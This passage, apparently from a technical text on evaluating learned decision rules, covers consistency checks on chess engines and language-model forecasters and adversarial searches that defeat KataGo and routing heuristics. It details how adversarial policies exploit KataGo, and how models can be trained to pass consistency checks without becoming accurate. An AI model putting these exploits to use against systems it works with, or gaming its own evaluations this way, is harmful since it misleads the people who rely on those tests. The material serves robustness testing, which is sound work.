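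Ben-Michael and colleagues found the same pattern in 1,891 real cases. The safe rule classified more people as low risk when they gave a violent offence a low enough weight, and kept the existing scoring when the weight was high. For the overall recommendation on cash bail, the data were too noisy to justify any change. The county had randomly decided in each case whether the judge would see the scores, which allowed weaker assumptions, but it had not randomised the scores themselves.

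The guarantee depends on the limit on extrapolation being correct. If the offence rate without a flag were really 20%, removing the flag would cause 15 extra offences per 100 people instead of five, and no one could learn this from the records beforehand.

### When to run a randomised trial

A randomised trial assigns people to the new rule or to existing practice by chance, so unrecorded factors balance out on average. A trial is needed when a decision depends on a difference that a plausible unrecorded factor could explain, or when reasonable modelling choices reverse the result. It is also needed when the rule recommends treatments that doctors have almost never given, unless a credible limit on extrapolation bounds the harm. More records of the same kind would help if the effective sample size is small, but they would not correct for an unrecorded factor.

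A trial needs more patients to detect a smaller benefit. If the AI Clinician reduced deaths from 16.4% to about 8%, as claimed, a trial with fewer than 500 patients would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a fall of two percentage points would take about 10,000 patients.

Two trials have tested giving less fluid and earlier vasopressors, the general direction of the AI Clinician's advice. Physician's Weekly's *Restrictive vs Liberal Fluid Strategies Similar for Sepsis-Induced Hypotension* reports no significant reduction in deaths among 1,563 patients. In 2026, the ARISE FLUIDS trial compared similar strategies in 1,000 adults at 51 hospitals, according to MRINZ's *Landmark Australasian Study Finds No Survival Benefit from Earlier Vasopressors*. Patients in both groups spent a median of 76 of the first 90 days alive and out of hospital, according to St Emlyn's *To squeeze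 or not to squeeze. The ARISE-FLUIDS trial*. Neither trial tested doses tailored to each patient, so they don't refute the AI Clinician, but they make it unlikely that its large estimated benefit would come just from giving everyone less fluid and more vasopressor.

Few learned rules in medicine have been tested prospectively in people. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 healthcare studies from 2016 to 2026 that trained rules on existing data, and found that only three included such a test. Unlike records of past treatment, a prospective trial would also show whether doctors follow a rule's advice.

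If a full trial is too expensive, an organisation can randomise a small share of the decisions made under its existing rule. If Dane County had withheld the flag at random from one in ten people with exactly four points, every 1,000 such cases would have provided about 100 observed outcomes without a flag, which Ben-Michael and colleagues could only bound. This is reasonable only if experts are unsure which option is better and the people affected have suitable protection.

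## Testing decisions for consistency when no outcome can be checked

Off-policy evaluation needs a record of what happened after each decision, but some decisions leave no such record. Nobody can yet score a forecast about 2035. If a judge keeps a suspect in jail, nobody learns whether that suspect would have offended on release. A tester can still run a consistency check, which means applying the rule to several related cases and seeing whether its answers could all be right together.

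### What a contradiction proves

Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr set out the general scheme in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. The tester looks for a relation $P$ between cases and a relation $Q$ between answers, such that $Q$ must hold for the true answers whenever $P$ holds for the cases. A rule $f$ is consistent if, for all cases,

$$P(x_1, x_2, \dots) \implies Q(f(x_1), f(x_2), \dots).$$

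For example, a team can win a tournament only if it survives the group stage. If a forecaster gives it a 50% chance of winning and a 40% chance of surviving the group stage, at least one of those forecasts is off by 5 percentage points or more, since smaller errors could not account for the 10-point gap. The check doesn't show which forecast is wrong.

Software testers also often have no independent way to know a program's correct output, a difficulty they call the oracle problem. Metamorphic testing, which dates from 1998, instead checks whether the outputs for related inputs are consistent with each other. Someone testing a route planner may not know the shortest route across a city, but they know that closing a road cannot make the shortest route shorter. Fluri and his colleagues describe their checks as a form of metamorphic testing.

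### Chess positions that must have the same value

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr tested Leela Chess Zero, the learned engine that other researchers compared with endgame tablebases. Leela rates a position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win), and here it used 400 steps of search. There were four checks:

- **Forced move.** If a player has only one legal move, making it should not change the rating.
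- **Recommended move.** Making the move that Leela considers best should hardly change the rating.
- **Mirrored position.** If White and Black exchange positions, and the turn passes to the other colour, the rating for the player to move should stay the same.
- **Transformed board.** If there are no pawns and nobody can castle, rotating or reflecting the board should not change the rating.

| Check | Positions | Ratings differ by more than 0.05 | By more than 0.25 | By more than 0.5 |
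|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformed board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Mirrored position | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

On 0.6% of the transformed boards, about 1,200 positions, at least one of Leela's ratings must have been off by more than 0.125. That rate is not directly comparable with the others. The other positions came from a database of real games, while the transformed boards were artificial positions in which both sides had the same four pieces. The test on the transformed boards also recorded the largest difference over seven transformations.

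Some of the failures would have lost games. In one position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook move. After that move, it lowered its estimate to 0% because White could now force checkmate.

Eight times as much search reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6, depending on how large a difference counted as a failure. The relationship was close to a straight line on logarithmic scales. If this trend continued, reducing failures a hundredfold would take 160 to 6,000 times as much search.

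Fluri and his colleagues also used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines the positions that give the largest differences. With Leela at 1,600 steps, random sampling found differences above 0.75 in 0.01% of positions, and the genetic algorithm found them in up to nine times as many. But the genetic algorithm found differences above 0.05 in only 8.9% of positions, compared with 15.0% for random sampling. Random sampling is therefore better for estimating how often a rule contradicts itself on a given kind of case, while a directed search is better for finding the worst contradictions.

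Stockfish, which searches differently, also failed all four checks on some positions.

### Early results on forecasts and bail

The same 2023 work tested two language models that are now old, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, on questions about future events. When asked separately about an event and its opposite, GPT-3.5-turbo gave probabilities whose sum missed 100% by more than 20 points in 52.6% of cases. GPT-4 did so in 10.9%. GPT-4 improved much less on Bayes' rule, which requires

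$$\Pr(A \mid B)\Pr(B) = \Pr(B \mid A)\Pr(A),$$

because both sides are the probability that $A$ and $B$ both happen. It seriously violated this rule in 58.8% of cases, compared with 68.6% for GPT-3.5-turbo. Random variation between runs explained less than a fifth of the serious violations in a test with reworded questions.

To test bail decisions, Fluri and his colleagues took the records of 1,560 real suspects and made versions with more or less serious criminal histories. In 78 cases (5%), GPT-3.5-turbo denied bail on the real record but granted it when the criminal history was more serious. The model's bail decisions were inconsistent less often than its forecasts, perhaps because each case had only a few facts.

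Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) extended the forecasting test to ten checks in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They counted a failure when forecasts contradicted each other at least as badly as giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed the check on opposites in more than half of cases.

They also tested whether more consistent forecasters were more accurate. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. On one set of questions, forecasters who violated a rule for conditional probabilities less tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.92 between violations and the Brier score. On another set, the correlation for the check on opposites was −0.36, so the more consistent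 forecasters were slightly less accurate. There were few forecasters, and part of any correlation arises because better models tend to do better on both measures.

### Measuring incoherence as a betting loss

A set of probabilities can pass several separate checks and still be inconsistent as a whole. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, test the whole set at once by treating each probability as the price of a bet that pays 1 if the event happens. If the probabilities are inconsistent, someone can profit whatever happens by combining bets into what philosophers call a Dutch book.

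In one example, a model gave a 40.00% chance that a share's next daily return would fall in one range, 38.33% that it would fall in the adjoining range, and 81.67% that it would fall in either, although the two separate chances add up to only 78.33%. If bets are priced at these probabilities, a bettor who buys a third of a unit of each separate bet and sells a third of a unit of the combined bet collects 0.011 at the start. The later payments cancel, so this is a guaranteed profit.

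The largest guaranteed profit per unit staked is

$$\ell = \min_{\pi}\ \max_i\ |\pi(E_i) - p_i|,$$

where $p_i$ is the stated probability of event $E_i$ and $\pi$ ranges over every possible assignment of probabilities to the outcomes. The true probabilities are one such assignment. At least one stated probability must therefore be wrong by $\ell$ or more, which is the reasoning from the tournament example applied to any number of questions.

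Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 language models 14 questions about a share's next-day return, each in a separate session, for 100 combinations of share and date. The average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. A profit of 0.199 means that, on average, at least one of the 14 probabilities was off by 20 percentage points or more. Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, but the two measures ranked the models in nearly the same order (rank correlation 0.91).

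Daily share returns are hard to predict, so chance strongly affects any forecaster's accuracy over 100 cases, but it has much less effect on whether a model contradicts itself. The incoherence scores separated 101 of the 105 pairs of models with 95% confidence, whereas the Brier scores separated 32. A consistency test can therefore reveal differences between models that would take much longer to show in the outcomes.

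The amount of incoherence also depends on how the tester asks. It rose when Andrews and Sarkar added questions linking two shares or several days. Irrelevant details in the prompt could raise it tenfold, and even a relevant news headline increased it.

### Newer models

Newer models still give inconsistent forecasts. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) examined a forecaster that combines GPT-5.1 with news searches. Its probabilities for an event and its opposite should sum to 100%, but the mean squared error of that sum was 0.047, so a typical sum was off by roughly 22 percentage points.

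*JevBench* (Feng, 2026) tested 21 small models that companies can use to sort messages and make routine decisions, such as whether a customer wants a refund. The test has 50 relations between answers and counts an answer as consistent if it is within 5 percentage points of what the relation requires. Scores ranged from 56.5 to 83.9 out of 100. The models were particularly weak on negation. The probabilities of "yes" for a question and its negation should add up to one. They added up to about one in only 7% of tests when the negation was worded "Is it false that the answer to the following question is yes?", and in 42% when the wording was more natural.

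Inconsistent answers matter to a company whose software combines them. If one step runs when the model rates "the customer wants a refund" as likely, and another runs when it rates "the customer does not want a refund" as likely, a single message can trigger both. Accuracy scores are a poor guide to consistency. Among 14 models with a similar design, accuracy ranged only from 82% to 89%, but consistency ranged from 64 to 84. Two of the 21 models also changed their answers depending on which other questions came in the same batch.

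*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested general-purpose language models, which Feng did not. It gave 18 of them 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. On average, these five answered every variant correctly on every repeat in only 86% of families, so a typical one gave at least one wrong answer in about 19 of the 136 families.

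The correct answers are known in this test, so it measures whether a model is consistently right. But the five models could nearly always answer correctly, since they succeeded on every family when Kelly and colleagues gave credit for one success in four tries. In many of their failures, a model's repeated answers would therefore disagree, which a tester could notice without an answer key. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped less with perception than with text.

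Each family started from a question that at least one of five leading models had got wrong, so the 86% is not an estimate of reliability on easy questions in general. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* also reports that leading models made significant progress on the test over the previous six months.

### Finding wasteful plans without knowing the best one

Consistency checks can also show that a plan uses more resources than necessary. For example, the bin-packing rule c12 uses 100 bins for 100 items of size 70. If every item grows to size 72, c12 uses only 50 bins, because two items then leave 6 units of room in a bin, which it accepts as a tight fit. Any packing that holds the larger items also holds the smaller ones, so the original items would fit in 50 bins too. A tester can therefore identify the 100-bin packing as the faulty answer without calculating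 the optimum.

*Detecting Non-Optimal Decisions of Embodied Agents via Diversity-Guided Metamorphic Testing* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to simulated household robots. The paper calls a plan non-optimal if it completes the task but a more efficient plan would too. One robot took 367 steps to reach a toilet, but only 113 when the researchers added an intermediate goal on the way.

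They use four relations, none of which should produce a cheaper plan:

- The robot first heads towards some other object for a few steps, then continues to its goal.
- The tester replaces one action in the plan with an irrelevant one, such as raising an arm, and the robot plans again from there.
- The task becomes stricter, for example picking up a pillow instead of just finding it.
- The room changes only in appearance, such as the lighting or the material of the furniture.

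A filter selects a varied set of tests to run so that they do not keep exposing the same weakness. In experiments with four planning models, an average of 31.9% of tests exposed a wasteful plan. The rate ranged from 18.7% to 67.2%.

A shorter route after a detour proves that the first route was longer than necessary, but not that the robot chose badly given what it knew. A robot that has to search an unfamiliar home may find the shorter route by luck on its second attempt. In Simon's terms, its first route was not substantively rational, but the procedure that produced it might still have been sensible. A single violation is therefore weak evidence against the robot, but a high rate of violations across many homes is harder to attribute to luck. The relations also can't detect a robot that wastes the same number of steps with and without the change.

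*Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source tool for running tests like these. The tool wraps around the simulator in which a reinforcement-learning rule acts, and lets the tester change the starting conditions before a run or the observations and actions during it. It works with one agent or several and records each run for later analysis. The tester has to supply the relations to check. One example in the paper is that a spacecraft should use more thrust to land when gravity is stronger. This expectation about good piloting is less certain than a law of probability, so the tester should investigate a violation before calling it a fault.

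### Consistent and always wrong

Passing a consistency check is necessary for a rule to be right on every case, but it is not sufficient. The shop with the perishable product shows how far apart the two can be. Its best order is $a + 0.8(b-a)$ when demand is uniform between $a$ and $b$, but a tester who did not know this formula could still work out some relations that the best order must satisfy:

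1. If every possible level of demand rises by 10 units, the order rises by 10.
2. If every possible level of demand doubles, so does the order.
3. A higher cost per unit short never lowers the order.

A rule that always orders the lowest possible demand, $a$, passes all three checks for every range, but its expected cost is always five times the optimum. With demand between 80 and 120, its expected cost is 80 a day instead of 16.

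The first two relations imply that the order must have the form $a + k(b-a)$, but they do not determine $k$. A fourth relation narrows the choice. If the costs of a shortage and a leftover are swapped, the order should move to the same distance from the opposite end of the range, for example from 112 to 88. The rule that orders the lowest demand fails this check because its order stays at 80. A rule that always orders the average passes all four checks but still costs 56% more than the optimum for every range.

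Similarly, in Feng's test, a reference program that ignores the text and gives every possible answer the same probability scored 89.4 for consistency, higher than all 21 real models. Its accuracy was 39.8%, the same as guessing. The program gives a statement and its opposite a probability of one half each, so the two add up to one, and rewording a question doesn't change its answers because it ignores the text. It loses points mainly on relations where the probabilities must depend on what the options mean. For example, when two options are merged, the new option's probability should be the sum of the original two.

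### Training a rule to pass the checks

A developer who trains a rule to pass consistency checks may produce a rule like Feng's reference program. Making a model's probabilities more even moves its consistency score towards 89.4 without changing its most likely answer, and therefore its accuracy. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster who always answers 50% passes several of their checks.

Improving one kind of consistency may not improve the others. Fluri and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite. Serious violations on opposite questions fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but those on reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Paleka and colleagues built a program that sends a model related questions and adjusts its forecasts to remove contradictions. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks the program used, but did not reliably improve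 on other checks or in accuracy.

Removing a contradiction between forecasts may not help. Suppose a forecaster gives 90% to an event and 30% to its opposite. The nearest consistent pair is 80% and 20%. If the event happens, this correction lowers the sum of the two squared errors from 0.10 to 0.08, and if it doesn't, from 1.30 to 1.28. The total error falls by 0.02 either way. But someone who cares only about the first forecast is worse off if the event happens, because its squared error rises from 0.01 to 0.04. If the event doesn't happen, both forecasts are still far off after the correction.

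Yuan and colleagues had more success by training on outcomes as well as consistency. They gave a small language model the GPT-5.1 forecaster's probabilities and reasoning for a group of related questions, and trained it to improve the forecasts. The training penalised high Brier scores on questions with known outcomes, contradictions within each group, and large departures from the original forecasts. They then tested the model on later questions.

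| Method | Change in Brier score (negative is better) | Change in contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model with the forecaster's reasoning | −9.3% | −82% to −90% |
| Average of ten forecasts of the same question | −6.6% | −42% to −53% |
| Nearest consistent set of probabilities | −2.8% | −100% |
| Untrained language model asked to reconcile the forecasts | +4.0% | −100% |

The two methods that removed every contradiction produced less accurate forecasts than the trained model, which left some in place. Without access to the forecaster's reasoning, the trained model improved the Brier score by only 2.7%. The reasoning probably helps the model identify which of two conflicting answers has better support, since the probabilities alone cannot show this.

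*Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes a penalty on incoherence that doesn't require known outcomes, and cites earlier experiments in which training made models' probabilities more coherent. It is safer to add such a penalty to a score that rewards informative answers than to replace the score with it. Testers should also keep some consistency relations secret from the developer, since success on the known ones may not carry over to others.

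### Choosing relations that are valid

A consistency check is valid only if the true answers must satisfy it. For example, rotating a chessboard leaves the value of a position unchanged only if there are no pawns, because pawns move in one direction. If a tester overlooks such a condition, a correct rule can appear to fail.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates*, studied learned programs that imitate slow simulations of flowing air or water. They accept a relation only if it meets four conditions:

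1. The relation has a basis in physics or in how the software works.
2. The case meets the conditions for making the change. A mirror-image test of flow around a cylinder, for example, needs a symmetrical channel.
3. The changed case is still a valid problem, and the tester knows how its answer should correspond to the original one.
4. The violation that counts as a failure is larger than the error of the measurement itself.

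One of Li and colleagues' models had a typical one-step error of about 2% on ordinary cases, but broke mirror symmetry by roughly ten times as much. The simulation was not exactly symmetrical, so they treated this result as a stress test rather than a proven fault. They also recorded cases outside a relation's domain separately from model failures.

A relation can be right for one rule and wrong for another, even when both rules receive the same inputs. *SANE* (Ludwick and Hsiao, 2026) tests language models that grade text. Adding relevant detail to a summary should lower its score for concision but may raise its score for coverage. Changing the formatting should not affect a score for factual accuracy but may affect one for professionalism. For each test, the authors check whether the relation suits what the grader is supposed to measure, whether the altered text contains the intended change,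 and whether the expected effect applies to that text. For graders of factual accuracy, their tests ranked 11 models in much the same order as a benchmark with human labels (a rank correlation of 0.85), while an existing set of fixed tests had a correlation of 0.10.

Some valid relations are useless as tests because almost no answer can violate them. If three statements each have a probability of 60%, the probability that all three are true must be at least 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6 − 2 = −0.2, which every answer satisfies. In Feng's test, the corresponding limit was zero or lower in 84% of cases, so a high score on that relation is weak evidence that a model is consistent. The tester can find such relations in advance by calculating the limits from the model's other answers.

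The tester should also measure random variation, because many language models give slightly different answers to the same question. This requires first repeating some questions word for word, then setting the threshold for inconsistency above the usual variation. If a rule's answers vary too much to set a useful threshold, the rule has already failed a simple consistency test.

Fluri and his colleagues note that their scheme does not directly fit predictions that influence what they predict. Suppose a traffic service forecasts a jam on a bridge if nobody hears the forecast, and no jam if it broadcasts a warning that sends drivers elsewhere. The two forecasts look contradictory but can both be correct, because they describe different situations. The tester therefore has to state in each question whether anyone will act on the answer.

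## Searching for cases on which the rule fails

A consistency check can expose a wrong answer only on cases the tester tries. If a rule fails on one case in 100,000, a random sample of a few thousand cases will probably contain no failures. The tester can instead deliberately search for cases on which the rule does badly, which are called adversarial inputs.

### What random tests miss

Suppose a rule fails on a fraction $p$ of cases. It then passes $n$ independent random tests with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the $p$ for which that probability is 5%:

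$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 1,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%. A company that then uses the rule a million times could see up to about 3,000 failures. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the company would need about three million tests without a failure.

The limit also assumes that future cases resemble the tests. On a hundred items of size 70, c12 uses twice as many bins as necessary. A tester who draws 100 item sizes at random from 20 to 100 has about one chance in $10^{191}$ of drawing that case, but a warehouse could receive such a shipment any week. An opponent can choose a failing case every time, however rare such cases are in random tests.

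### A Go program that loses to weak players

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 by 19 grid. A player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and wins by controlling more of the board. KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download, learned by playing against itself and combines a neural network with search, as Leela does in chess.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program, the adversary, only to beat KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its internal weights. The training differed from ordinary self-play in three ways:

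1. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo and not to imitate it.
2. When the adversary looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. A self-play program predicts replies with its own network.
3. The first opponent was an early, weak version of KataGo. Once the adversary won often enough, the researchers moved it on to later versions and then gave KataGo more search.

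The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, and training it took 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

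They repeated the training against the patched program. The new adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo usually rates its own chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and often sees the danger only one move before the capture. The attack also works on the unpatched program:

| KataGo's search steps per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
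|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 steps, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million steps take more than an hour per move on good home hardware, so search is not a practical defence. (With only 50 games, the last figure could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%.)

The adversary is bad at Go and loses to amateurs. It also won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other Go programs, partly because it kept predicting KataGo's moves.

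People had more success using the attack against other programs. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it from the game records and used it without a computer's help. According to the project's page *Human games*, Pelrine beat the strongest program on a public Go server in 14 of 15 games, and Leela Zero in six of nine. Pelrine also won after giving the server's program nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would be almost certain to win. Other players have since used the attack against several more programs.

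KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals had practised with it. As far as Wang and colleagues know, though, nobody had exploited either weakness before their targeted search, which used about 14% of the computing that went into training KataGo.

### Attempts to defend KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a version using only 32 steps of search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the defended versions, and it won 47% of games against one using 4,096 steps.

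Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence after more training and tried two others. In one, they alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's network with a transformer, the type of network used in language models. KataGo's usual type of network builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, and they suspected that this reliance on local patterns made it judge large groups badly.

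| Defence | Search steps per move | New adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, version of December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, version of May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Each row is a different adversary. The first used a new trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones even though the rule against repeating a position stops it from recapturing. The others all used variants of the ring attack whose differences human players find minor. Of the two adversaries that attacked the nine-round version, one trained with less than 5% of the computing used to train that version, and the other with 26%.

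The defences did help. KataGo learned to beat each known adversary with fairly little computing, and new attacks on the defended versions won less often or needed more computing. In the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. Training against a large enough collection of attacks might therefore protect a Go program completely, but nobody has shown this.

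The transformer's failure suggests that the old network type did not cause the weakness. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likelier cause, because a program that plays only against itself may never explore the positions it misjudges. KataGo has since adopted transformers for its strongest networks. AI Sensei, a company that sells game analysis, reports in *Transformers are here* that these networks misread complicated fights less often. This is evidence of better ordinary play, but the earlier experiment gives no reason to expect the new networks to resist an adversary.

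Outside games, too, fixing one weakness can expose another. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested a neural network that corrects errors in quantum computers. An attacker trained to cause wrong corrections succeeded 91.2% of the time. After the network was trained on such attacks, the same attacker's success rate fell to 16.2%, and the network's accuracy on ordinary cases fell from about 96% to 94.5%. A newly trained attacker then found a different weakness.

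### Average strength and worst-case strength

A player's rating measures average results against the opponents it happens to meet. Exploitability measures how much the best possible opponent could gain. Let $u(\sigma, \pi)$ be opponent $\sigma$'s average result against player $\pi$, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and let $v$ be the opponent's result when both play perfectly. Then

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) = \max_{\sigma} u(\sigma, \pi) - v \;\ge\; u(\sigma_0, \pi) - v$$

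for any opponent $\sigma_0$ that somebody has actually found. If the players take each colour equally often, $v$ is 0.5. The adversary's win rate of 97.3% then gives KataGo with 4,096 steps an exploitability of at least 0.473, when the maximum is 0.5. A player that anyone could beat every time would hardly score worse.

KataGo is undoubtedly strong on average. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 with a head start of two stones. Shin was not confident of repeating the result, and had said before the match that nobody can currently beat AI in an even game, according to IBTimes Australia's *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* (2026). Pelrine, a far weaker player, had beaten an earlier version of KataGo after giving it nine stones, because he knew where to look for a mistake.

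Small games show the same weakness. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) describes an attacker that removes some of the legal moves available to agents trained by self-play. In simple poker games, choosing which moves to remove did 2.2 times as much harm as removing them at random when the game had 50 states, and 4.8 times as much when it had 5,531. Random testing would therefore have understated the danger more in the larger game. (An attacker who can delete moves has more power than a Go opponent.)

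How much a worst case matters depends on who or what chooses the cases. A fraud detector faces people who will repeat any trick that works, so its owner should care about exploitability. Nobody chooses a warehouse's shipments to defeat its packing rule, so the owner can weigh a bad case by how often it is likely to occur.

### Posing the search as an optimisation problem

Training an adversary is itself trial and error, and cannot prove that no worse case exists. An exact solver sometimes can, if someone can describe both the rule and the optimum in equations. MetaOpt, a tool from Microsoft and university researchers, does this by solving

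$$\max_{x \in X} \big[\text{OPT}(x) - H(x)\big],$$

where $x$ is a case, $X$ is the set of cases that the user considers possible, and $\text{OPT}(x)$ and $H(x)$ are the values that the optimum and the heuristic achieve.

One of its targets was a heuristic that Microsoft uses to route traffic between data centres. The heuristic sends every small demand along its shortest path and then routes the large demands optimally with the remaining capacity. This saves time because the slow optimisation has fewer demands to handle.

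An invented network shows how the heuristic can fail. The links from A to B and from B to C can each carry 10 units, and a longer detour from A to C can carry 4. The demands are 10 units from A to B, 10 from B to C, and $s$ from A to C, where $s$ is at most 4 and so counts as small. The optimum sends the small demand along the detour and serves $20 + s$ units. The heuristic sends it through B, which takes capacity from both large demands, and serves only $s + 2(10 - s) = 20 - s$. The gap is $2s$, so it is largest at $s = 4$, where the heuristic serves 16 units and the optimum 24. Just above 4, the demand no longer counts as small and the gap disappears.

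A solver chooses the demands and both routings at once. Maximising the gap makes the optimal routing as good as possible, but it would also make the heuristic's routing as bad as possible, so MetaOpt adds equations that only the heuristic's real choice can satisfy. If the solver finishes, it proves that no case in $X$ has a larger gap than the one it found. If it stops early, it can still report the worst case found so far and an upper limit on the gap.

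Karimi, Rouhana and colleagues (2025) report in *Robust Heuristic Algorithm Design with LLMs* that this search found realistic traffic on which the Microsoft heuristic performs 30% worse than it should. In this traffic, as in the example, a few large demands share links with many smaller ones. Microsoft had adopted the heuristic because such traffic is uncommon.

The method needs a mathematical model of the heuristic, and solving that model is slow. Karimi and colleagues tried using language models to write such models, but the language models could not do so reliably. An exact search of this kind is far from feasible for a network the size of KataGo's.

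### Feeding the bad cases back into the design

Karimi and colleagues also used the traffic cases to improve the heuristic. Their system, Robusta, extends FunSearch, which normally scores each new program on random cases. Scoring on the adversarial cases alone led to better programs. Showing the language model where the heuristic's choices differed from the optimal ones helped more, and first turning those differences into short suggestions helped most.

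Robusta also divides the bad cases into groups and writes a separate heuristic for each. For the pattern in the example, it wrote one that places large demands first, which would serve all 24 units. An operator can pick a heuristic by looking at the day's demands, or run several and keep the best result.

In the worst case, Robusta's heuristics did about 28 times better than FunSearch's, without losing speed or average performance. Heuristics designed on a medium-sized network also cut the worst shortfall on a network of 196 nodes from 46% to 27%. However, all the adversarial cases came from analysing the original heuristic, so the new heuristics may have weaknesses of their own, as each defended version of KataGo did.

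RAISE addresses this by repeating the search as the rules change. Liu, Figalli and colleagues (2026), in *RAISE*, state the aim as

$$h^* = \arg\max_{h}\ \min_{s \in \mathcal{B}_\varepsilon(S)} \text{score}(h, s),$$

where $S$ is the set of training cases and $\mathcal{B}_\varepsilon(S)$ contains every case within a distance $\varepsilon$ of one of them. A language model writes the heuristics. Every five generations, a genetic algorithm looks within that distance for a mix of item sizes on which the current best heuristic does badly, and adds it to the training cases. The language model plays no part in this step, which keeps it cheap.

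Liu and colleagues tested the resulting rules on bin packing with five distributions of item sizes that training had not covered. With 5,000 items and a capacity of 200, Best Fit used 1.9% more bins than the lower bound. The rule from a search without adversarial cases used 4.8% more, and the rule from RAISE at its best setting of $\varepsilon$ used 1.7% more. At the other three settings, RAISE's rules used 1.9% to 2.9% more, so the advantage over Best Fit depends on a setting that the developer must choose before knowing how conditions will change. The best setting beat Best Fit in nine of 12 combinations of capacity and sequence length, and the three exceptions were all short sequences of 1,000 items.

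In practice, RAISE is also less strict than the formula. Selecting heuristics by their single worst case made the search unstable, so RAISE averages their results over the cases it has collected. Good results on some cases can then outweigh a very bad result on another, as happened in the GPU admission test. Liu and colleagues do not prove that the alternation converges on the best rule.

### Worse cases for standard heuristics

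FunSearch can also write programs that generate hard cases. In *The Art of Being Difficult*, Nikoleit, Anand and colleagues (2026) used it this way on several well-known heuristics. They then simplified the most promising programs by hand, looked for the pattern behind them, and tried to prove how badly the heuristics could perform on cases that follow it.

One target was Best Fit when the items arrive in random order, which rules out arranged sequences like the one that forces it to use 17 bins instead of ten. The worst known ratio of bins used to the optimum was 1.3. The new work raised it to 1.5 with a construction that is easy to check on a small case, with six items of size 1/6 and seven of size 1/7. Two bins are enough, one for each size, but both must be exactly full. If Best Fit mixes the sizes in a bin, it wastes some space and needs a third bin. It avoids the third bin only if the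 first six items are all sixths or all sevenths, which happens in 8 of the 1,716 possible orders. On average it uses 2.995 bins, a ratio of 1.498, and larger versions approach 1.5. The true worst ratio is between 1.5 and the proved upper bound of 1.7.

Nikoleit and colleagues also ran local search, which makes small random changes to a case and usually keeps those that make the heuristic perform worse. Both automatic methods had 30 attempts.

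| Heuristic | Worst known before | Local search | FunSearch | FunSearch with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best Fit, random order | 1.3 | 1.478 | 1.497 | 1.5 |
| Rounding method for placing fuel along a circular route | 2 | 2.11 | 3.05 | 4.65 |
| Nemhauser–Ullmann method for choosing items by weight and value | 2 | 1.93 | 646.92 | No fixed limit |

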